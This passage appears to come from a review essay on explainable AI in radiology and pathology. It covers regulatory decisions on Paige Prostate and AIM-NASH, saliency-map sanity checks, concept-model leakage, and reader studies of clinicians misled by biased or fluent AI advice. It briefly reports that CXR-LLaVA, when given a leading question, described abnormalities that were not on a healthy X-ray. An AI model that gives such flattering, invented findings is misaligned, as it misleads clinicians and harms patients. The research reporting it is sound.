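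Harrison.ai argued in its petition that radiologists readily detect such changes because they look at the images themselves. FDA rejected this on April 1, 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency answered that the patient's true condition may not be known until the software has already contributed to a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, a doctor often cannot tell a correct mark from a false one without a biopsy. FDA added that, over several years, it had put every application under one of the product codes on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or results. Many of those applicants already had an authorised product.

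The biopsy argument also limits what a concept explanation could achieve, because a radiologist can confirm that a mass has an irregular border and still not know whether it is cancer. The argument is weaker when the mistake is visible in the image, as when software marks the letter "R" as a fracture. But the petition was about changes to a product, and a radiologist who catches several such mistakes may still not realise that a new version makes them more often than the old one.

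### Paige Prostate

FDA has tested marks on images most thoroughly in pathology. Paige Prostate, which it authorised in September 2021, examines digitised slides of prostate biopsies. If the software classifies a slide as suspicious, it marks the single point with the highest probability of cancer. Otherwise, it displays a message that no area of interest is available.

The mark shows the pathologist where to look but doesn't name a feature to check there. According to FDA's decision summary, reproduced by Innolitics, the device doesn't measure or grade tumours. *Paige Prostate for prostate cancer*, a briefing from NICE, which advises Britain's health service on new technology, describes a system that also measures tumours and grades them on the Gleason scale, the usual scale for how aggressive a prostate cancer looks. The output a pathologist sees therefore depends on what a regulator has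 authorised as well as on what the software can compute.

Paige first tested the mark without any users. Three pathologists outlined the cancer in image sections without knowing where the software had put its marks, and the correct area was whatever at least two of them had outlined. The software succeeded on a cancer slide only if it flagged the slide and put the mark within a set distance of that area. It succeeded on 294 of 311 (94.5%). It didn't flag nine of the others, and it correctly flagged the remaining eight as "suspicious for cancer" but marked the wrong place, which FDA's summary counts as a failure.

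On 417 benign slides, the software raised 25 false alarms, which the summary attributes to blurred scans, pen strokes and other artefacts. A mark could be most useful in these cases, because a pathologist who sees it on a pen stroke has an obvious reason to ignore it. In repeat scans, the mark stayed on the cancer in 56 of 57 scans on one machine and in 53 of 55 across three machines.

These tests check whether the marked tissue contains cancer. They show that it usually does, which is what a pathologist needs to know, but they do not measure faithfulness, which is whether the mark reflects what the software based its result on.

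The second test was a reader study in which 16 pathologists (14 generalists and two specialists) read 527 slides. Cancer was present in 171 of the slides, and nearly half of those contained a tumour no larger than half a millimetre. Each pathologist read a slide unaided, recorded an answer, and immediately reread the slide with the software's classification and mark. The possible answers were "cancer", "no cancer" and "defer", which meant asking for more stains or another opinion. The analysis counted "defer" as positive.

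| Average of 16 pathologists | Unaided | With Paige Prostate | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 89.5% | 96.8% | +7.3 points (3.9 to 11.4) |
| Specificity | 88.4% | 89.5% | +1.1 points (−0.7 to 3.4) |

The gain in sensitivity was uneven. Two generalists who had found only about three-quarters of the cancers unaided improved by 24.0 and 19.3 points. The other 14 pathologists gained 5.3 points on average, and the two specialists among them 2.9. Most of the improvement came from pathologists deferring slides rather than calling them cancer. The average pathologist moved 13.3 cancer slides out of "no cancer", 10.6 of them to "defer" and 2.8 to "cancer".

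Paige advertised the result as a 70% reduction in false negatives. The figure is consistent with FDA's tables, in which the average number of missed cancer slides falls from 18.0 to 5.4. But FDA expected the benefit per patient to be "substantially lower than 7.3%". A typical patient has 12 to 14 biopsy samples, often with cancer in several, so a pathologist who misses it on one slide may still find it on another. In practice, pathologists can also order extra stains, which the study did not allow.

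It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the mark. The aided reading always came second, so some of the gain may have come from looking at a difficult slide twice. The pathologists also received the classification and the mark together, and the word "suspicious" alone might have led them to the same tumours.

The published tables group slides by the true diagnosis, not by whether the software was right, so they don't show how often pathologists caught its errors. As a rough estimate, if the software made mistakes as often as in the first test, it wrongly flagged about 21 of the 356 benign slides and called about five of the cancer slides benign. The average pathologist changed six benign slides from "no cancer" to something more suspicious, five of them to "defer". If false flags caused all six changes, the pathologists followed a little over a quarter of the false flags, usually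 by asking for more tests, though some of the other wrongly flagged slides may already have looked suspicious to them. The average pathologist withdrew a correct suspicion on fewer than one cancer slide, which suggests that a false "not suspicious" result rarely led them to dismiss a cancer they had seen. One possible reason is that they had to commit to an answer before seeing the output, which Paige Prostate's instructions also require in normal use.

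The authorisation created a new class for pathology software, 864.3750, whose rule mentions heat maps directly. eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology* requires makers to describe how they tested outputs such as "image overlays, image heatmaps". Bench tests must assess the output, for instance by checking whether it locates regions correctly, and makers must also compare users with and without the device. The FDA's 2025 draft only recommends testing explanations, but the law requires makers of pathology products in this class to test the overlay. As with Paige's mark, a maker can meet this requirement by showing that the overlay falls in the right place.

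### AIM-NASH

PathAI's AIM-NASH comes closer to a concept explanation. It assesses biopsies for MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. The software grades fat, inflammation, scarring and ballooning (swelling of damaged liver cells), and uses overlays to show the pathologist where it found them.

Pathologists graded these features by eye long before the software existed. On the scale that drug trials commonly use, fat and inflammation each score from 0 to 3 and ballooning from 0 to 2, and the sum measures how active the disease is. Scarring has a separate scale. The calculation resembles the second half of a concept bottleneck model, except that doctors chose the concepts and the formula. Suppose the software reports fat 2, inflammation 1 and ballooning 1, and the trial requires a total of at least 4. If a pathologist looks at the marked cells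 and decides that they are not ballooned, the total falls to 3 and the patient no longer qualifies.

In March 2025, the human medicines committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued a qualification opinion on the tool, its first for an AI-based method, according to EMA. The opinion lets the committee accept evidence from the tool as scientifically valid when it assesses new MASH treatments (VPH Institute, *EMA qualifies first artificial intelligence tool to diagnose inflammatory liver disease (MASH)*). PathAI (2025) says the opinion covers both selecting patients and measuring a trial's main or secondary results. FDA qualified the tool for drug trials later in 2025.

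Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool in fatty liver disease* reports that the committee justified its decision by the tool's scores, finding that they determine disease activity reliably and with less variability than the current standard, a consensus of three pathologists. PathAI trained the model on more than 100,000 annotations that 59 pathologists made on over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials.

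Low variability is especially valuable in a drug trial because random differences between pathologists can hide a treatment's effect. However, consistent scores can be inaccurate. If the software always graded ballooning one point too high, a comparison between drug and placebo might still be valid, since the error would affect both groups. But the same error could admit the wrong patients to the trial, and it would matter even more if a doctor used the score to decide someone's treatment.

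Consistent scores also do not prove that the overlays are right. The software could mark the wrong cells as ballooned and still give the same grade as experts. Ruling this out requires a separate test in which pathologists judge the marked regions themselves, as they did for Paige's mark. The European opinion was reportedly based on the reliability of the scores, so it is weak evidence that the agency regarded the overlays as a reason for trust.

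The overlays may still matter a great deal in use. CLP, a trade magazine for clinical laboratories, reports that the tool assists a single central pathologist. She now reviews the software's work in a role that trials previously gave to three people who corrected one another, and the overlays are much of what she has to check it against. If she tends to agree with whatever they show, the scores will vary less and the arrangement will look better by the committee's measure.

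AIM-NASH is the strongest case so far of regulators accepting concept-level output, but they accepted it as a measurement of named features that trials already needed. The ballooning grade is part of the result, not something PathAI added to justify another answer. The acceptance covers only drug trials, so a hospital could not cite it as grounds for using the software to diagnose patients.

### What the public record leaves out

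Nobody seems to have published a count of how many authorised AI devices explain their outputs, or of how many makers tested an explanation separately. Existing totals count only products. Carey counts at least 255 FDA clearances of radiology AI through the 510(k) route in 2025. In pathology, Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026) counts 51 AI devices up to April 2026, of which only seven analyse whole slides.

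FDA identifies AI devices for its list mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries, but a similar search for "heat map" would not reliably show which products explain their findings. A coloured area may be the finding itself, like Paige's mark, or an account of how the model reached it, and a short description may fit both. The search would also miss any explanation that a company used during development and never showed to users.

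The FDA's 2025 draft has a section on public summaries and includes a sample with a "model card", a short fact sheet about the model. More uniform summaries would make products easier to compare, but they would not show whether readers catch the software's errors unless companies also reported how readers responded to wrong outputs. A study like Paige's would need one more table to report this, because the company already had every pathologist's answer from before and after seeing the software's output.

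## Tests of whether explanations describe the model correctly

Paige tested whether its mark fell on cancer but did not test whether the mark was faithful to the model. Researchers have tested other explanations for both faithfulness and plausibility. The classic experiments on heat maps date from 2018 to 2022. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly repeated those experiments on newer models, and have also begun to examine concept explanations.

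### Scrambling the network

If a developer replaces the heart-failure system's adjustable numbers with random ones, the system loses everything it learned about hearts, so a faithful heat map ought to change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Compute the heat map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the numbers in the layer nearest the output with random ones, and compute the map again.
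3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original, for example by ranking the pixels by importance and correlating the two rankings.

A companion test used a network trained on randomly shuffled labels, so that each X-ray, for example, was paired with a random diagnosis. A network can memorise such labels, but it does no better than chance on new images. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, the maps cannot be explaining how images relate to diagnoses.

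Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed the test. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when the whole network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. On a chest X-ray, an edge detector would trace the heart and the diaphragm, which a radiologist might well find convincing. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) reports that eye specialists have rated Guided Backpropagation highly.

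Some methods gave a mixed result, which a toy model can explain. If the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the x's are pixels and the w's are learned numbers, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the learned numbers changes the map. Some methods multiply the gradient by the image, which gives (w₁x₁, w₂x₂). Where a pixel is zero, the product is zero whatever the network has learned, so the map keeps the shape of the picture. Integrated gradients is a popular method of this type, and Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird in its map after randomising several blocks of layers. The signs of the values no longer matched the original at all, but someone looking at the map would hardly notice.

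Arun and colleagues ran the layer-by-layer test on chest X-rays, using one dataset for pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and another for pneumonia. A method passed if its map from the scrambled network differed from its original map at least as much as the maps of two randomly chosen patients differ from each other. Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax, and two failed on pneumonia.

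| Method | Photographs and digits (Adebayo and colleagues) | Pneumothorax (Arun and colleagues) | Pneumonia (Arun and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Plain gradients | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | Mixed | Fail | Fail |
| XRAI | Not tested | Fail | Fail |

The results for plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation on pneumothorax are the reverse of the earlier ones. This may be partly because Arun and colleagues measured similarity with SSIM, by which even Grad-CAM's maps stayed close to the originals in the 2018 experiments. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome also depends on the task and the data. In its experiments, each image contained several objects but only one determined the label, so a good map had to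 pick out that object. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. A manufacturer therefore cannot cite a pass on photographs as evidence about X-rays, or a pass on pneumonia as evidence about heart failure.

The randomisation test is still in use. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapted it to networks that draw boxes around objects, like those on a driver-assistance display. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer type of image model and found that the maps changed a great deal after randomisation. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". This claims more than the test can show, because a map can depend on the network and still describe it badly. Passing the test is therefore only a minimum requirement, although failing it is good evidence against a method.

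### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines

A more common kind of study tests whether the map highlights the disease. The largest of the older comparisons is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021). Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays as the reference, and three others did the same task as a human benchmark for the maps. Grad-CAM was generally the best of seven methods, but its overlap with the reference was on average about a quarter worse than the second group's. The gap was wider when the measure was only whether the map's brightest point fell inside the outline. The maps were least accurate on small findings and complicated shapes.

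The network's accuracy did not guarantee a good heat map. It recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very accurately (AUROC 0.969), yet the heat map's brightest point fell on the device in only 36% of cases. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that either the network or the heat-map method could explain the mismatch.

Arun and colleagues give an example of how a faithful map could fail such a comparison. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube, so a network may learn to recognise the tube. A faithful map would then highlight the tube, much of which lies outside the area that radiologists outline. Outline comparisons measure only plausibility, and the less plausible map would be more informative here, as with the letter "R".

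The chest X-ray experiments also show that a high overlap score may be weak evidence that a heat map describes the model correctly. Arun and colleagues averaged the boxes that experts had drawn around pneumonia in earlier patients and used this one fixed picture as the explanation for every new patient. It scored 0.465 on a scale where 1 is perfect, higher than seven of the eight heat-map methods. The eighth, XRAI, scored 0.519. XRAI also had the best score on pneumothorax, but it failed the randomisation test on both datasets because its maps changed too little when the network lost everything it had learned.

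Recent studies of Grad-CAM differ on how plausible its maps are. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans and judged that 37 highlighted the right slice and none pointed to the core of the lesion. In *PulmoX-Net* (2026), clinicians reviewed 100 maps of chest X-rays, rated their plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average, and found that 95% corresponded at least partly to the expected region.

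The second result comes from an easier test, which counted partial matches and included only X-rays that the network had classified correctly. It therefore left out the wrong answers, which are the cases where a doctor most needs a warning from the map. Even among the correctly classified X-rays, clinicians looking at the maps saw signs that the network was attending to artefacts in 9% of cases.

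### Agreeing on what the highlighted area contains

Even a correctly placed highlight doesn't show what the network recognised there. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, tested whether radiologists at least infer the same thing from such highlights. At a conference in 2019, they showed 36 radiologists images from 20 lung screening scans, along with occlusion maps from a cancer-detection model, and asked them to describe the highlighted areas in their usual vocabulary.

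The radiologists marked 41 distinct areas, but everyone who marked an area agreed on its main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", in only five cases (12%). Unanimity is a demanding standard for so many people, and average agreement was higher, from 50% to 72% depending on the type of case. The radiologists also saw only one slice of each scan, whereas in practice they would scroll through the slices to see whether a round spot continues as a vessel. The 12% figure therefore exaggerates the problem, but a substantial minority still read the same highlight differently from their colleagues.

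In three of the scans, the model had misclassified a benign finding as cancer. Most radiologists called the highlighted areas nodules, and they used several terms that suggest malignancy more often than they did for the benign cases the model classified correctly. The highlighted areas looked suspicious, so the map gave the radiologists little reason to overrule the model. However, three cases are very few, and the radiologists knew the model's prediction, which may have influenced their choice of words.

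### Faults in concept explanations

A concept explanation removes this ambiguity by naming what the model found, but it can go wrong in other ways. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. One is leakage, which occurs when a concept score carries information that the concept's name does not express. Suppose again that the sickest patients have their X-rays in bed with a portable machine. A network trained to get the final answer right could learn to score an effusion 0.95 on a portable film and 0.85 on any other. In the formula from the first section, that difference alone raises the probability of heart failure from 74% to 78%. The radiologist would read "effusion", look at the film and agree, without knowing that part of the score depended on which machine took the X-ray.

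Leakage undermines the main advantage of a bottleneck model, which is that the answer depends only on the listed concepts. The answer is still calculated from those concepts alone, but their values now carry information that their names don't describe. Leakage could also cause corrections to make the model less accurate, because replacing 0.95 with a plain "yes" discards hidden information that the formula uses. This is one possible reason why a version of Koh's knee model did worse after correction. Developers can reduce leakage by training the two stages separately, so that the second stage learns from true yes-or-no concepts instead of decimals.

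Concept activation vectors have a different weakness, because they depend on the example images the developer picks. If most of the developer's effusion films came from portable machines, the vector for "effusion" would point partly towards "portable machine". A colleague using films from another hospital could get a different score for the same network. Mollapour and colleagues add that the choice of internal layer can change the result.

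The audit method ConceptSMILE repeatedly hides or alters parts of an image and records how each concept score changes. It then fits a simpler model to these changes, giving more weight to the smaller alterations. The test used retinal photographs, with concepts such as lesions and blood vessels, and compared two systems for producing the concepts. One, based on the outlining program MedSAM, located the concepts more accurately, and the simpler model fitted its score changes well (R² of 0.85, where 1 is perfect). The other, which links images to text, was more faithful for blood vessels and more stable under some kinds of image artefact.

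Placement accuracy measures plausibility, while the reactions to altered images provide evidence about faithfulness, and the two systems did not rank the same way on both. The R² measures only how well the simpler model imitates the concept scores, so it can be high even when the concept is wrong. The audit also covers only the step from image to concept. For the heart-failure system, it could show that "effusion 0.9" depends on the blurred corner of the lung, but not how much the diagnosis depends on the effusion.

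Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) mainly measure agreement with doctors in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*. Their model, XpertXAI, extends their earlier lung cancer model to six labels, including pneumonia and pleural effusion, and uses 17 concepts chosen by a radiologist. They compared the concepts given by XpertXAI and two other models with those in the written reports of 3,590 X-rays. XpertXAI had an F1 score, which combines the share of stated concepts that are right with the share of true concepts found, of 0.842. XCBs, a bottleneck model that finds its own concepts, scored 0.799, and CXR-LLaVA, a chatbot that describes X-rays, scored 0.658.

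The comparison favours XpertXAI because it was trained on concepts extracted from reports in the same way. Its explanations also contained two concepts and those from XCBs contained five, so XCBs had more chances to include a wrong one. The F1 scores are higher than the published precision and recall allow if F1, precision and recall all use the same kind of average. Recalculating F1 from the published precision and recall gives about 0.82, 0.70 and 0.53, so the ranking stays the same but the margins are uncertain.

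One radiologist also rated the explanations for 60 of the X-rays. Grad-CAM and two other heat-map methods mostly scored 0 out of 3, while XpertXAI got full marks for every healthy film and most of the cancerous ones. These ratings again measure plausibility, since a radiologist will naturally find a list of radiologists' terms more relevant than a coloured patch. CXR-LLaVA's failure is more revealing. Its explanations sounded like a radiologist's report, but their content depended on the wording of the question. When the question assumed that a healthy film showed cancer, the model often described abnormalities that weren't there.

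A concept model that is correct for most patients can still be wrong about an individual patient. If a model lists five concepts, each correct 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole list is correct for only 77% of patients (0.95⁵). *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often correct diagnoses rely on wrong concepts in models that select concepts one at a time and stop once they have enough for a diagnosis. Across five medical image datasets, 27.1% of the correct diagnoses from the strongest existing method relied on at least one concept that was wrong for that image. For one photograph of a melanoma, every method reached the right diagnosis, but the three older methods each used one or two false findings.

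Their own method, ReCAP, reduced the share to 9.6%. It measures the remaining doubt about the diagnosis as

G = 1 − (sum of the squared probabilities of the possible diagnoses)

For a choice between two diagnoses, G is 0.5 when they are equally likely and 0.18 when one has a probability of 90%. For each unused concept, ReCAP estimates the probability of each possible answer and the doubt that would remain after it, then picks the concept that best separates the competing diagnoses. It can abstain on a concept when the image is unclear. At the end, it removes any concept that the diagnosis does not need. It uses fewer than half as many concepts as the strongest rival method, which by itself leaves less room for error.

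The 27.1% does not measure unfaithfulness, because these models compute the diagnosis from the concepts and may have used a false finding on the list to reach it. In that case, the explanation describes the model correctly even though it is wrong about the patient. A radiologist who checked the list would find the mistake and might reject a correct diagnosis because of it.

### Validation instead of explanation

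In 2021, Ghassemi and colleagues and, separately, Babic and colleagues argued that post hoc explanations cannot justify trust in an AI's decision about an individual patient, and that careful validation should be the basis for trust instead. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2026 position paper by Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, including Ghassemi, makes a similar case about deep networks in general. It argues that if a separate explanation matched the network's computation completely, the network would already be understandable and the explanation would be unnecessary. If the match is incomplete, the explanation is unfaithful or, at best, its faithfulness is unknown. Afroogh and colleagues distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which rests on consistent and checkable performance. They want experts to verify a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes,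 without requiring an account of its inner workings.

The dilemma is too strict, because an incomplete explanation can be correct about what it covers. An occlusion map reveals little about how a network works, but it shows how the score changed when a grey square covered the lung base. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests on photographs and on both kinds of X-ray, so those tests don't show that post hoc explanations are generally unfaithful.

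The tests give much better support to the claim that a user cannot tell a faithful map from an unfaithful one by looking. Guided Backpropagation's maps resembled the output of an edge detector, the bird remained visible in maps from a partly random network, and XRAI's maps matched the experts' boxes even though the method failed the test. Even when a method passes, any single map may still be unfaithful, because the tests compare methods over many images. The argument about individual decisions is therefore strong when a doctor accepts the answer because the map looks sensible, but weaker when an odd-looking map prompts her to look again, since a second look does little harm if the map is wrong.

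None of these experiments shows that validation alone is enough to justify trusting a system. A validation study gives an average, and a system that is right for 95% of patients may be wrong for the one being treated. The study can also miss the system's reliance on a false clue if that clue is present in all the test data. Supporters of validation could fairly reply that doctors accept the same uncertainty when they prescribe a drug based on a trial without fully understanding how the drug works.

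According to Arun and colleagues, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concludes from the weakness of post hoc explanations that developers should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes settings and build models that are interpretable in the first place. She argues that this need not reduce accuracy, especially when the data consist of meaningful features. An X-ray consists of pixels, so a model has to extract the meaningful features first, which is where leakage and false concepts arise. XpertXAI's results are consistent with her claim about accuracy, with an F1 score of 0.866 for the diagnosis against 0.740 for an ordinary network. But interpretability by design only guarantees that the answer comes from the listed concepts, and the ReCAP figures show how often one of those concepts can be false.

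Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to locate disease when the doctor mainly wants to know where it is. On pneumothorax, a network trained on outlines scored 0.404 for overlap, compared with 0.224 for the best heat map. A manufacturer can validate the network's outline like any other finding, but the outline doesn't explain a separate network's diagnosis.

Another reply is that developers and auditors should be the ones to use post hoc explanations. Afroogh and colleagues accept that these explanations are useful for debugging, and the test results support that use better than they support reassuring a doctor about one patient. The method still has to pass the randomisation test, because a map that doesn't depend on what the network learned can't reveal its mistakes. But an auditor can tolerate some bad maps, since she looks at hundreds and treats them as clues. If many of the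 pneumothorax maps highlight chest tubes, she can test the network on patients who have no tube yet. If accuracy falls sharply, she has evidence of the fault that doesn't depend on the maps.

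## Experiments with heat maps and other explanations in radiology

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether doctors act on the warning when a heat map highlights something irrelevant. They gave clinicians advice from deliberately biased AI models. The 457 participants came from hospitals in 13 US states, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* (2023). Participants read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

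Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that relied on irrelevant features. About half of the clinicians saw only the predictions, while the others also saw heat maps. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time, and the table shows how much their accuracy changed with AI.

| Change in accuracy from baseline | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
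|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023) describes heat maps that revealed the model's fault by explicitly highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But clinicians who saw the maps did only 2.3 points better with the biased model than those who did not (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). Given that interval, the maps could have undone more than half of the harm from the biased model or added slightly to it.

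This result counts against the idea that an implausible heat map prompts a useful second look. The clinicians may not have looked again, or may have done so and drawn the wrong conclusion. A clinician can only make sense of a red patch over a bone if they know that an AI model can mistake thin bone for a sign of lung disease.

### Changing one's mind after a heat map

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, followed the same people through several steps, whereas Jabbour and colleagues compared different groups of clinicians. The participants were 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. Each received three examinations of an arm or hand, drawn at random from 21, and decided whether anything was wrong. They then saw a heat map and could reconsider, and finally saw the AI's verdict with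 its confidence as a percentage. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

| Average accuracy | Before any AI | After the heat map | After the AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Injury or disease present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |

When the AI was right, the heat map did not improve accuracy, but the verdict did. When the AI was wrong, accuracy slipped after the heat map and again after the verdict. The heat map's clearest effect was a significant fall in accuracy on examinations that showed injury or disease.

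Students were more easily swayed than qualified radiographers. They reported changing their minds after 23.5% of heat maps, against 14.3% for the radiographers, and after 32.7% of verdicts, against 19.3%. By the end, wrong advice had lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 points and the radiographers' by 4.3. Both groups' trust in the AI had also fallen by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 5, but this did not prevent its errors from misleading them.

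The size of these effects is uncertain, partly because more than 40% of participants viewed the X-rays on a phone. Participants also answered separately for each image after the heat map, but only once for the whole examination after the verdict. A fracture may be visible from only one angle, so someone who correctly saw no fracture in the other view could have been marked wrong. This could make the heat map look worse compared with the verdict, but it does not explain why accuracy fell between the first and second looks at an image.

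### Marked regions and similar cases

Developers can also draw a box around the suspicious area, which is easier to read than a heat map. Gaube and colleagues tested such marks in 2023 by giving physicians diagnostic advice on chest X-rays, with or without an annotation on the image. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the annotations helped physicians who were not specialists in the task, while specialists did not improve significantly. However, all of the advice was correct, so a mark that simply made physicians agree with any advice would have produced the same gain.

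A larger online experiment in the United States in 2022 compared boxes with prototype explanations, which placed the patient's X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. The 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays, looking at each one before seeing the advice on it. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two.

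| Correct final diagnoses | Box on the X-ray | Prototype comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes were clearly better when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the two formats did about equally badly, and the small difference could be chance. Whether the advice was right or wrong, physicians went along with it more quickly when it came with a box, spending roughly four seconds less considering it. The format did not significantly affect their confidence or how useful they found the advice, so they seem not to have noticed that it influenced them.

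Over-reliance does not explain all of the low accuracy under wrong advice, because some films were difficult and physicians who rejected the advice could still choose another wrong diagnosis. On one film, only 54% of physicians diagnosed a broken rib even when the AI's advice correctly identified it. When the AI suggested a lung nodule instead, 8 of 58 found the fracture. The experiment had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it can compare the two formats but cannot show whether either is better than no explanation.

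The AI advice was simulated. Three radiologists drew the boxes and chose the comparison films to imitate a good system, so even the explanations for wrong answers looked professional. A real model that makes a mistake might put its box in an absurd place, which would make the mistake easier to notice. The experiment is still a fair warning of what happens if developers make explanations more plausible without making the answers more accurate.

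Nicolson and colleagues tested prototype-based explanations from a working model. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age by eye from 65 ultrasound images. They did this first alone, then with the model's estimates, and then with explanations that showed similar images and heat maps. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimates, and to 14.3 with the explanations. The second fall was not statistically significant.

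Since an age estimate is a number, reliance can be measured as a matter of degree:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 200 days, the model estimates 220 and she settles on 213, she has given the model's estimate a weight of 13/20, or 0.65. Nicolson and colleagues found that same average weight before they added explanations. Afterwards it was 0.71, not a significant change. The share of cases in which participants relied on the model when it was closer to the truth than they were, or ignored it when it was further away, rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, which could also be chance. Confidence rose significantly, but only from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale.

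Individual results varied widely around the averages. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when the explanations appeared, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Participants who said the explanations had helped them did tend to improve. But nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who those participants would be, so a hospital could not use these results to decide which of its staff should see explanations.

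The experiment had only ten participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The task was also unusual, because sonographers normally calculate fetal age from measurements. The model alone was off by only 9.4 days, so participants would usually have done better to accept its estimate. Some participants said the explanations were confusing, which may reflect a weakness of this model. Prototype explanations rarely get much testing. Of 101 medical imaging papers that Le and colleagues analysed closely, 26 offered explicit explanations of this kind, and only four tested whether they were faithful.

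### Fluent text

A written explanation such as "hazy opacity at the right base, consistent with pneumonia" gives more information than a heat map and sounds more like a colleague. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared such text with Grad-CAM heat maps in an experiment with 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays with suggestions from an AI, which were right 70% of the time. The suggestion appeared alone for 20 X-rays, with a heat map for 20, with text for 20 and with both for 20.

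Across all films, the explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. When the AI was wrong, however, readers with text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than readers with heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than readers with both. Readers with text alone agreed with the AI more often in general, 67.3% of the time compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

Part of the reason may be that the model first chose a finding and then wrote an explanation for it, using phrases learned from real radiology reports. If it wrongly chose pneumonia, it would still write a competent-sounding case for pneumonia. Kayser and colleagues suggest that the text's assertive or humanlike tone leads people to trust it too much.

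They also asked three radiologists to rate how much of each explanation was factually correct for the image. This is different from faithfulness, since a statement can be true of the lungs without having influenced the model. Explanations helped when they were sound for right answers and poor for wrong ones. In those cases, text and heat map together raised accuracy by 6.3 points compared with no explanation. When a wrong answer came with a sound-looking explanation, or a right answer with a poor one, readers given heat maps did 4.9 points worse than readers given no explanation.

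Some of the smaller effects disappeared when Kayser and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, but the benefit of the combination in the matching cases remained. This finding is of limited use to a hospital, which cannot know in advance which cases those are. Developers could still learn from it that an explanation is useful as a warning if it gets visibly worse when the answer is wrong. A heat map that highlights an odd place does this better than text that is always well written.

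On average, the participants ranked text first, although it had misled them, and heat maps last, below no explanation. They also judged the system with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, even though the same classifier produced the answers for both. Explanations increased the time per film from 36 seconds with none to 43 with both kinds, but did not change how often participants called a finding definite instead of possible.

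### Step-by-step reasoning from a language model

Not all written explanations have this effect. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging of the experiments, with 101 US radiologists who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, for 2,020 assessments in total. The radiologists typed their own diagnoses, as they would at work, instead of picking from a list.

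Chance determined what help they received. One group of 24 had none. The others saw advice from GPT-4, a language model that can also take in images, in one of three formats:

- 24 radiologists saw a short answer that named a diagnosis, with little or no justification.
- 30 saw a differential diagnosis, meaning a list of the five most likely conditions in order, with a brief comment on each.
- 23 saw a diagnosis with the reasoning set out step by step, a format known as chain of thought.

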